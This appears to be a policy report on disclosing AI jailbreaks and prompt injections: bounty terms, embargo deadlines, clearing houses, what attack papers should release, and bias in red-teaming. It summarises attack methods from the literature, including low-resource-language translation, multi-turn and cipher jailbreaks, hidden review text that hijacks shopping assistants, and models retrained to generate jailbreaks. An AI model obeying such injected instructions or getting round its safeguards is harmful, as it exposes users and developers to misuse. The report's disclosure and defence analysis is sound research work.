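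### Getting the same result twice

Companies rarely act on a report they can't reproduce, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024) describe this problem at Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Staff sometimes couldn't reproduce an attack even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models responded differently, and a flaw could disappear and come back as the company adjusted a model. Staff couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken or the attack worked only about once in a hundred tries.

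If an attack works once in a hundred tries, staff trying to reproduce it would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Without a success rate in the report, they can't know when to give up.

Longpre and Appel propose a standard AI Flaw Report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and includes tags that help the company set priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they also want statistics on how often the bad output appears.

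Some companies set a minimum success rate for the attacks they accept. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent only if they work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating attacks that worked by chance, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage at scale. A hidden instruction that works 10% of the time would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

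### Finding everyone affected

Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so telling one developer can leave the customers of the others exposed. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack that lets an eavesdropper infer the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation. The researchers notified 28 providers.

Few research groups can manage that. Lent and colleagues point out that a team can test more models by buying more computing time, but disclosure depends on personal contact with each company, which is hard to automate. Companies add to the work by asking for separate reports. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Anthropic tells researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to write to each organisation.

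A researcher may not even know which companies are involved. The bakery's assistant probably runs on a model from a much larger company, whose name doesn't appear on the bakery's website. A researcher who jailbreaks the assistant might report the jailbreak to the bakery, which can't retrain the model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that businesses like this forward such reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use.

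People other than developers can sometimes reduce the harm. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to recover reasoning that companies hide from their users. The researchers used it on public datasets, and some of the reasoning they recovered contained secrets. They told the model providers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. A fix to the models would not have removed the material already online.

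Each extra recipient is also another place from which the attack can leak. For illustration, if each of 28 companies had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 43% (1 − 0.98²⁸). As a compromise, the researcher could give full details to companies whose models are known to be vulnerable and send the others a short warning with an offer of more. The Whisper Leak team did something similar, supplying working demonstrations only to providers that asked.

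### Companies with nowhere to send a report

Piao and colleagues looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that make AI products. They found no disclosure channel, not even an email address, at 96 of them (36%). Among companies that develop models, only 8% had no channel.

The study also reports that jailbreaking was in scope in 27% of cases, but that percentage covers only the 11 companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaking. Three of them accepted reports of it and eight excluded it. Those three companies make up about 1% of the full sample. Prompt injection was in scope more often, with ten companies accepting reports of it and four excluding it.

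Most of the remaining companies had no policy or had one that didn't mention AI flaws. They may still accept reports. The coding tool Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. The study also couldn't see the terms of private programmes. But a researcher with a dangerous jailbreak needs to know in advance whether anybody will read the report, and can't find that out from the policy at most of these companies.

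The largest developers have changed their programmes since the study. In 2026 their terms for jailbreaks were as follows:

| Developer | Type of jailbreak | Where to report it | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal, biological | Private bounty, up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Cyberattacks, Fable 5 only | Open programme, unpaid | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
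| Anthropic | Other | Email address | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Universal, biological | Private bounty, $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement required |
| OpenAI | Other | Excluded from the public bounty, with occasional private campaigns | Not stated |
| Google | All | Feedback tools inside each product | Not stated |
| Meta | All | Excluded from the disclosure programme | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | All | Email address | Not stated |

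The email addresses are a weak substitute for a programme. Anthropic's was in the terms of its general bug bounty, published in May 2026. Anthropic promises there to acknowledge a report within three business days, but the terms exclude jailbreaks, so it isn't clear that the promise covers them. Barton-Cooper sent evidence of a chemical-weapon jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they had to contact people they knew on the right teams to get attention, which most researchers can't do.

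### Google's case against jailbreak bounties

Google's objections are the most detailed. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's reward programme. First, a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Second, the programme rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Third, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully preventing them may be impossible.

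Google kept the exclusion when it launched a new AI programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme also excludes prompt injections, but it pays for attacks that change or leak a victim's data. In effect, Google bases its rewards more on the damage an attack does to another user than on the method.

The argument about sessions holds when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not when a user gets instructions for a weapon, because the people the weapon could harm are outside the session.

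Duplicate reports are a problem and a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but a company can receive reports without paying for them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties suggest a way to limit the problem. They judge a jailbreak by the answers it gets to a fixed set of questions. The top rewards are for universal jailbreaks, and both companies can pay less for weaker results.

The third objection is partly right. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A company may stop a particular attack within days, even if it never stops them all. That is a good reason to report the worst attacks, but the company shouldn't promise a complete fix.

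The feedback tools that Google offers instead are poorly suited to serious findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and got no acknowledgement. They also tried a form for unlawful content, which carried a warning that submitting it didn't guarantee any action. Both tools are for reporting a single answer, so neither has a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of questions.

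Google is more liberal about publication. Brown and Jaycox summarise its position as "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google does ask for reasonable notice and makes this a condition of any reward.

### What researchers sign away

The highest-paying programmes require confidentiality. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". In July, OpenAI (2026) made that bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

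Companies have good reasons to want some confidentiality. If a participant published a biological jailbreak before the company could respond, someone might use it to get help with a weapon. Anthropic's terms also protect its test questions and classifier details, which would help anyone trying to get past the classifiers. Fixes are also partial, so a slightly altered version of a "resolved" jailbreak may still work.

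These reasons justify keeping the prompt and the dangerous answers secret, possibly for years, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements in practice protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They propose agreements that keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. This seems right, because customers and regulators learn a lot from hearing that a company took four months to fix a jailbreak, while attackers gain little.

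The agreements can also prevent researchers from warning other companies. A participant who submits a biological jailbreak to Anthropic's bounty needs Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI that it also works on ChatGPT. Yet in its general disclosure policy Anthropic asks researchers to tell every affected organisation, and in its general bug bounty it promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. The programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such reports. The strictest terms therefore apply to biological weapons, where a warning to other developers could matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an exception for warning other developers and governments. Until companies adopt one, a researcher should ask for written permission before submitting.

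Strict terms may also discourage the people the companies most want to hear from. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. A $50,000 reward addresses that risk, but it does little for academics, whose careers depend on publishing.

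Anthropic sets deadlines for disclosing flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, it aims to share details after 30 days for the more severe flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. By contrast, its biology bounty has no deadline for disclosing jailbreaks. The comparison is not entirely fair, since software can usually be patched and a leaked biological jailbreak could be far more dangerous than most bugs, but the lack of a deadline applies even to a bare statement that a jailbreak was found.

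### Transluce's 60-day limit

Evaluators can set their own deadlines for publication unless they have agreed not to. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has one of the more detailed policies, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (current version August 2026). Transluce wants to give developers time to prevent harm while keeping its own freedom to publish, partly because publication gives developers a reason to fix problems.

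The policy treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- People widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally reports conventional security flaws to the developer first and publishes no more than 60 days later. It does the same for a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks or serious failures involving hacking and biology. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort. If a flaw may affect other companies' models, Transluce may tell those companies too.

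Transluce classes most other problems as behavioural flaws, including flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice of these, based on whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect or harm the public.

The distinction makes sense because an embargo affects the two cases differently. If a chatbot encourages distressed users to harm themselves, a criminal gains almost nothing from knowing this, but a parent could choose a different product. Waiting sixty days to publish would leave more users at risk. By contrast, publishing a universal jailbreak immediately would mainly help people who want to misuse the model.

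Because of the definition's third condition, a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix isn't a security vulnerability, so the general promise to notify the developer doesn't apply. The developer should still hear about it, since it could monitor for the attack or restrict the model. Transluce can choose to give notice anyway, but the policy would be clearer if severity alone decided who gets told and the chance of a fix affected only the length of the embargo.

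The policy also has five exceptions. Transluce may:

- withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as help with making weapons, especially for open-weight models
- keep some attack prompts secret so that it can test whether a fix works
- refuse advance notice to developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that retaliate against researchers
- depart from the policy if a contract for special access requires it
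- remove personal information.

The exception for hostile developers is the most debatable. It gives companies a reason to treat researchers decently, and it lets researchers publish without first alerting a company that might sue them. But if Transluce publishes a serious jailbreak without warning, much of the harm falls on the company's users and other members of the public. Warning the company through an intermediary would protect the researchers without causing that harm.

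The exception for contracts could matter more in practice, because the evaluators with the deepest access are the most likely both to find serious flaws and to have signed a contract. When a contract applies, Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy.

### Is 60 days long enough?

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication. Transluce would normally give at most 60 days' notice. Nasr's team gave OpenAI 90 days' notice of the flaw that exposed ChatGPT's training data.

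The Whisper Leak team began telling providers about the flaw in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. A 60-day embargo would have ended in August, before Mistral and Microsoft had acted, and a 90-day one would have ended before Microsoft had. But some providers declined to fix the flaw and several had still not replied after about five months, so waiting longer would probably not have helped their users.

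We can't tell from this whether a firm 60-day deadline would have exposed Microsoft's customers or made Microsoft work faster, but it shows that waiting for everyone is unrealistic. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 60 days, all five will be ready by then only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

A researcher can set the same deadline for every company and extend it only for those visibly working on a fix. A company shouldn't be able to delay publication by ignoring the report. The researcher also doesn't have to publish everything at the deadline. For a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, the researcher could announce after 60 days that it exists and which companies have responded, and keep the method private for as long as it works.

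### Checking the fix

Developers don't always tell researchers what they changed in response to a report. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that worked to some degree on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By early June, a Google model was giving shorter and less harmful answers to it. A few days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which no longer let customers turn off reasoning. The researchers had recommended this change to Anthropic, and someone at the company had assured them their report had reached the right teams. They don't know whether the report played a part in the change, though they would like to believe it did.

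Whether Google fixed the flaw deliberately matters for the decision to publish. If it did, it probably tested the fix on variations of the attack. If the improvement was a side effect of another update, the next update could undo it. The researchers are keeping their code private until there are adequate defences, which is sensible when nobody has confirmed a fix.

Even a confirmed fix may be narrow, because a company can train a classifier to recognise the exact examples in a report. Transluce keeps some prompts back, which is a good check for this. Suppose a researcher has 40 working prompts, reports 20 and withholds 20. If all the reported prompts stop working but 12 of the withheld ones still succeed, the company has mostly blocked the examples and left the weakness in place. The check should also include harmless requests, since a classifier that blocks far too much could otherwise pass.

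Sometimes a company denies that there is anything to fix. The hidden-reasoning attack built on a weakness that another researcher, Green, had reported in May 2026. According to Green, the providers didn't acknowledge any security implications. The later team reported the weakness again with full technical details and evidence from public datasets. All the providers acknowledged receiving that report, and afterwards the attacks stopped working. The evidence of harm may have persuaded them, although they could also have been working on a fix since May. Either way, a researcher whose report is dismissed should consider gathering better evidence before giving up or publishing.

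### When there is nothing to patch

The usual process has no natural end for an open-weight model. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a best effort to tell the developer and the sites that host the model. For a small project, they suggest emailing the creators or opening an issue on GitHub or Hugging Face. These issues are normally public, so the researcher should only ask for a private contact there, without describing the attack.

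Telling people about a problem can be useful even when no fix exists. Lent and colleagues cite LAION-5B, a large collection of images and captions that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, but companies had already trained models on it. No patch could undo that training, but the companies could at least decide whether to retrain or accept the risk.

The length of an embargo for an open-weight model should depend on what others can do to defend against the attack before publication. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can add a filter, and the developer can change the next version. Once they have had a reasonable chance to do so, waiting longer protects nobody unless the researcher plans to keep the method secret permanently.

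### One report for every company

Much of this work would be easier if a researcher could send one report to an organisation that passed it on to the affected companies. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this for ordinary software since 1988. It receives reports of flaws, coordinates fixes and publishes advisories afterwards. A company cannot indefinitely keep secret a flaw that has been reported to CERT/CC.

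In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a similar Disclosure Coordination Center for AI. Part of the idea now exists as FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026. Its developers examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, according to *FLARE-AI*. They found that every company and watchdog had its own form, asked for different information and rarely shared what it received. With FLARE-AI, the reporter answers a few simple questions, and the tool is designed to send a single report to everyone who needs it.

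One way to report an attack is through CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports enter VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Experts at CERT/CC and on the Software Engineering Institute's AI security team review each report and, if it is serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the businesses that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for software vulnerabilities, so that everyone knows which flaw is being discussed.

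Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that their flaw-reporting tool, which is still at an early stage, delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. So a researcher with an urgent jailbreak can't yet assume that a report will reach every developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that goes further. It would take reports all year, check who sent them and grade their severity by a common standard. It would notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder a bounty and help them publish. It would also release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

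Those statistics might be the clearing house's most valuable product, because nobody outside the companies can compare how quickly they respond. But it would also hold a large collection of attacks that still worked, which spies and criminals would want. It could reduce this risk by deleting the dangerous answers once a specialist had graded them and by keeping the most serious methods offline. CERT/CC has long experience of holding unpublished software flaws, which is a reason to build the clearing house on it.

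Funding is a harder problem because, under the proposal, the participating developers would pay the bounties and could leave if they disliked the grades or the statistics. Governments could require them to take part, or buyers could insist on it in their contracts. Companies would also have to change their non-disclosure agreements, since a researcher who has signed Anthropic's or OpenAI's current terms couldn't send the same biological jailbreak to a clearing house without permission.

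## What should a paper release, and who checks?

When an embargo ends, researchers still have to decide how much of the attack to put in their paper. They can print every prompt that worked, report only that a certain kind of attack exists, or choose something in between. Releasing less makes it harder for criminals to use the attack, but also harder for other researchers to check the results and for developers to build a defence.

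### Between full release and silence

| What the researchers publish | What attackers have to do without | Cost to replication | Cost to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description | Prompts and code | Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly | Developers who didn't get a private report must recreate the attack before they can test against it |
| Redacted examples | Whatever the researchers removed | Readers can judge the type of attack but can't rerun it | Developers can recognise the attack but can't measure how well they block it |
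| Code without working prompts | Prompts they could copy and paste | Others can repeat the method, but will get different prompts and perhaps a different success rate | Low for teams with the skill and computers to run the code |
| Full material, for vetted researchers only | Everything, unless somebody leaks it | Only approved people can check the results | Small companies and independent testers may not get approval |
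| Full material except for a held-back test set | Only the held-back prompts | Outsiders have to trust whoever runs the hidden test | Low, and developers can't train their models on the hidden part |

AI agents have rebuilt jailbreaks from the text of a paper alone, so a general description protects people only if it omits the details an agent would need. Withholding the code but explaining the method in full protects them much less. In 36% of the papers Lent and colleagues surveyed, the code was missing, the link was broken or the repository was empty. They think withholding code can even backfire, because criminals will find time to rebuild an attack while defenders are busy with alerts and repairs. Agents weaken this argument, because defenders can also use them to rebuild an attack in about half an hour.

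Lent's group also suggests that researchers who consider their code too dangerous to release should ask whether to publish at all. Sometimes they should publish anyway, because a warning that a defence is broken can help its users even without the code.

Redaction works only if the researchers remove the right part. A jailbreak prompt usually combines a forbidden request with wording that gets the model to comply. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) prints short attacks on four commercial models with the harmful content removed but the structure intact. This hides the request, which any attacker can supply, and leaves much of the wording that gets the model to comply. For a small open-weight model, the paper prints a whole prompt and cuts the model's answer short for ethical reasons, although anyone can download that model and try the prompt. The damage is probably slight, because the wording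 is familiar and the model is weak, but the same kind of redaction would be a serious mistake with a new and powerful jailbreak.

Like the prompts that Transluce withholds, a hidden test set can show whether a fix works beyond the published examples. But testing a hosted model means sending the hidden prompts to the developer's computers, which may record them. The set therefore stays secret from attackers for longer than from the companies being tested, so researchers have to replace it from time to time.

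### Three recent decisions

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one language model to attack three commercial chatbots in conversations of up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. The paper omits the prompts that worked and the descriptions of two of the five forbidden goals, though researchers can ask the author for them. Owiredu-Ashley argues that the exact wording could help attackers without a comparable benefit to research. The companies received no report before publication, because the tricks, such as presenting a request as academic work, were already well known.

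These two reasons don't fit together well. If the exact wording is valuable enough to keep from attackers, it is also valuable to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which may know the general trick but not that this version works on their current models. Emailing them the successful prompts would have taken little effort. The benefit to research is also larger than Owiredu-Ashley suggests. With only 15 conversations, a measured success rate of 27% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 52%, so somebody needs to repeat the test. At present, nobody can repeat it exactly unless one person answers an email.

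Owiredu-Ashley also lists the attacking model among the items released. Ordinary models often refuse to write jailbreaks (in early trials GPT-4 refused about 85% of the time), so Owiredu-Ashley retrained an open-weight model to stop refusing. Anyone who has this model can generate new prompts, which largely defeats the purpose of withholding the old ones. The added risk may still be modest, since the retraining took about ten hours on a single chip and a determined attacker could do the same. Owiredu-Ashley doesn't make this argument, and instead justifies the release with the expectation that people will use the framework mainly for defence.

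Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, had a better plan for notifying companies. Their program searches automatically for conversations that lead a model towards a forbidden answer. They keep the full collection of successful conversations private and share it only with the affected providers, who can use it for testing without attackers being able to simply copy it. Their results support this choice. The 40 most harmful attacks found on an open-weight model, tried unchanged on commercial models, worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7.

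The researchers withheld the prompts but published the search program with its settings and instructions. The program makes at most 100 attempts per forbidden goal and runs on open-weight models, so an attacker with suitable computers could produce a similar collection of prompts. Withholding the prompts stops people who can't run the program, but delays everyone else only for as long as the search takes. Holding the program back until the providers had time to respond would have made that delay more useful, but the researchers don't discuss this option.

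Alotaibi and Ahmed's program is cheaper to run. It needs one consumer graphics card and, in the tests with full records, a median of 24 queries to the target model per forbidden goal. They present the low cost as an advantage for security testing, and it is, but it also helps attackers. They also refer readers to released material for full records of how individual attacks developed. If those records include the final prompts, removing harmful content from the paper's examples does little to prevent misuse.

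Before choosing a partial release, researchers could give a colleague or an AI agent only what they plan to publish and see how long it takes to recreate the rest.

### What surveys of published papers found

Lent and colleagues drew their 80 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They searched for "security" together with the names of common attack types, then used titles and abstracts to pick out relevant papers from 2019 to 2024. They found no reports of coordinated disclosure, and no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. Some authors claimed that their work carried no risk, especially if it proposed a defence, but one team warned that attackers could study its defence to get round it.

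Sri Ramulu and colleagues read every paper from the four leading security conferences of 2024, so their figures don't depend on a choice of search terms. Of the 1,154 papers, 839 (73%) had no discussion of ethics. That share overstates the problem, because most of the 839 contained proofs, system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and reported no specific vulnerability. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038, or about a fifth. Researchers seem to write about ethics mainly when the rules on human subjects prompt them to, and those rules rarely apply to attacks on language models.

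*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), the survey closest to attack research, examines 54 papers on AI agents that hack autonomously. Happe and Cito found 35 by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and the other 19 among papers that cite one of two early studies. They excluded benchmarks and tools that only give advice.

In 31 of the papers, the authors acknowledged that somebody could misuse their agent, but only eight papers offered a concrete countermeasure, such as restricted access to the code or advice on detecting AI attackers. By contrast, 49 described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for example by running the agent in an isolated network. In nine papers (17%), the researchers had bypassed a model's safeguards to make it hack, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. The researchers behind three other papers did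 contact developers about dangerous abilities they had observed.

Happe and Cito describe these as gaps in reporting and don't accuse anyone of misconduct. A researcher may have told the developer without mentioning it in the paper, or only after publication. Nine papers are also too few for a firm estimate. If a quarter of all such papers mentioned telling the developer, a sample of nine would still include none about 8% of the time (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.08).

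Sri Ramulu's team also interviewed 24 security researchers and found that they had thought about ethics far more than their papers show. Several had abandoned projects on ethical grounds, which a survey of published work would miss. The interviewees had all agreed to talk about ethics, so they probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do.

If a paper doesn't say whether the developer knows about a jailbreak, readers have to either report it, possibly for a second time, or assume that someone else has. This is true even if the researchers behaved well.

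### What conferences require

USENIX Security, one of the four conferences in Sri Ramulu's survey, has changed its rules repeatedly. For 2025, its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* introduced ethics guidelines and an extra page for discussing ethics. Authors had to discuss the ethics of their research but did not have to follow the guidelines exactly. For 2026, USENIX required the discussion to be in a separate appendix and said it would reject papers that broke this rule before any reviewer read them. Authors had to analyse the effects on stakeholders, meaning everyone the research might help or harm, as *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains.

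The preliminary rules for 2027 are looser. USENIX now "strongly" encourages a labelled ethics section and expects established kinds of research to need little analysis. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

There is a case for this change. One of Sri Ramulu's interviewees thought that compulsory sections turn into boilerplate, and an author with a new mathematical proof may have nothing to add. But researchers who haven't noticed a problem will find a voluntary section easiest to skip. A conference could avoid both difficulties by requiring the section only for papers that present a working attack.

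Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six could reject a paper over ethics, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required every paper to have an ethics section. Two of the six gave authors just a sentence or two of guidance. Four asked for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities where relevant. A researcher who uses a jailbreak only to get an agent working may not think of it as a vulnerability, so Happe and Cito also want authors to report bypassed safeguards to the developer.

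The large machine-learning conferences rely more on standard forms. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers without a completed checklist, which included a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers could refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, and the chairs could reject it for serious violations. The ACL conferences, where many of the papers in Lent's survey appeared, also had a checklist, ethics reviewers and the power to reject. ICML required a statement on the work's wider impact, but authors who saw nothing worth highlighting could copy a stock sentence from its template. ICML should not allow that sentence in a jailbreak paper.

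Attack papers are also subject to rules on openness. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share code and data publicly and permanently, and even an accepted paper can be rejected if they don't. The 2025 call let authors explain why sharing was impossible. Attack researchers need an exception like this, because otherwise they must choose between a safe release and a publication. Rodríguez Béjar's group wrote its ethics analysis to fit the 2026 USENIX policy, and its decision to release the code but keep the prompts private may be partly a compromise between the rules on ethics and openness.

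Reviewers mostly have to rely on what the authors tell them. One of Sri Ramulu's interviewees doubted that a reviewer could determine whether research was ethical: "You can determine if they address the ethics issues in their write-up." Several security conferences have ethics committees that help with difficult papers, though members don't always know the field. Many interviewees wanted a permanent board that researchers could consult while planning a study, but it was unclear who would staff or fund it.

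An ethics committee can't undo an experiment, but it can still change what a paper releases, unless the authors have already put everything online. This often happens in a field that shares so much work before peer review. Of the 19 papers that Happe and Cito found outside Scopus, 68% had released code or attack prompts, compared with 40% of the other 35. The samples are small, so this difference could be due to chance. If a paper never goes to a conference, its authors may be the only people who check what it releases.

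### Writing a useful ethics statement

A formulaic ethics statement would fit almost any paper. The authors write that they aim to improve safety, condemn misuse and followed responsible practices, but they don't name anyone who could be hurt or anything they did differently because of that risk.

Rodríguez Béjar's group does much better than this. The researchers list the people affected, including their own team, who may find the outputs distressing, and organisations that rely on language models. They explain what they withheld and admit that attackers could adapt the general ideas. Their conclusion is weaker, because they judge that the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risks without linking this to their own results, such as how often the attacks worked on commercial models. They add that they should restrict further release if evidence of net harm appears, but by then people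 may already have copied the program.

Of the 54 papers on hacking agents, only four weighed the harms against the benefits and explained the decision to go ahead. Seventeen considered attackers among the people affected, and only two warned that better models would make the agent more dangerous. Happe and Cito recommend that every statement about an offensive tool include this warning, because the tool can become more capable without anyone changing its code.

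Suppose researchers have found a prompt injection that makes shopping assistants obey hidden text in bakery reviews. In a formulaic statement, they would hope that the work leads to safer assistants. In a useful one, they would write that:

- customers could end up at the wrong shop or, if the assistant can pay, lose money
- they told two developers on a given date, and one has released a fix
- they considered publishing the full attack program, but released only a test page with a harmless instruction, because the second developer's customers are still exposed
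- a skilled programmer could probably rebuild the attack from the paper in a day
- businesses that run the open-weight version have no fix yet, and should stop their assistants from reading reviews.

Reviewers can check several of these claims by asking for a copy of the report sent to the developers, confirming that the test page contains only the harmless instruction, and questioning the one-day estimate. If the authors considered only one way to release the work, reviewers could suggest another before publication.

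## How does the choice of harms, languages and testers bias red-teaming?

Bias can enter a red-teaming exercise before anyone scores an answer. Its designers decide which harms to look for, write the requests, pick the languages, recruit the testers and decide when to stop. Any of these choices can unintentionally bias the test, so that it treats some groups, languages or topics systematically differently from others.

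If testers report no failures, the model may be safe, or they may have searched too little or in the wrong place. The amount of searching is easy to account for. If a model fails 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so 300 attempts without a failure suggest that the true rate is below 1%. After only ten attempts without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 26% by the same standard. No formula corrects for searching in the wrong place. For example, a thousand attempts in English without a failure are little evidence that the model is safe in Kiswahili.

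### Who writes the list of harms

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of harmful requests. Those who reused a collection also adopted its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. If a popular collection such as AdvBench omits a category, dozens of studies can therefore fail to test for it.

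Researchers also rely on personal judgement to decide which requests to include. One interviewee chose mostly requests for illegal advice, which he thought more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another's team, building a collection about stigmas, kept those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third was working abroad and couldn't decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside the field. Only three came from industry, so company teams may do better.

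Collections of harmful requests can also be less varied than their size suggests. BeaverTails contains more than 100 harmful actions, but an interviewee who used it found that most were rewordings of the same action. If 300 requests are ten ideas each worded thirty ways, finding no failures is closer to passing ten tests than 300.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared conversations from three red-teaming exercises with conversations that users of a commercial system had flagged as undesirable, sorting them all into 20 topics. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but less than 1.5% of those from each red team. Anthropic's testers concentrated on crime and other malicious uses, while testers at the DEF CON hacking conference often went after passwords and personal data. Users may flag an answer because it is useless rather than dangerous,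 so the red teams weren't necessarily wrong to focus on other topics.

Even a list that looks complete can miss combinations. Weidinger's team found no significant difference between races, or between genders, in how often its model produced hate speech or stereotypes. But when the team looked at race and gender together, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers whose list had separate entries for race and gender would have missed this.

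One remedy is to let people who know a country help choose which harms to test for there. Before a red-teaming challenge in late 2024, testers from nine Asian countries helped identify the three main bias concerns in each country, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The testers included 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, and more than 300 people took part online. Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the biased answers they found took only one prompt. Testers did not need technical skill to trigger most of these failures, but they did need to know what to ask about.

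### English first

English appeared in 97% of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues surveyed. Only one paper dealt with a truly low-resource language, Tibetan, which has little digital text for a model to learn from.

This neglect already had consequences in 2023. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that translating forbidden requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages.

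Translation alone is now a much less effective jailbreak. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tried 47 requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven models. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, peaking at 17.4% in isiZulu. In 2023, a version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of a similar set of requests in Kiswahili.

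Attacks over longer conversations still worked, including in English. A program that sent machine-translated messages one after another succeeded in 73% of English conversations, 49% of isiZulu ones and 46% of isiXhosa ones. Bad machine translation may have made the models look safer in isiZulu and isiXhosa than in English. Marx and Dunaiski blame it for the models giving more nonsensical and irrelevant answers in those two languages. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the success rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in both languages.

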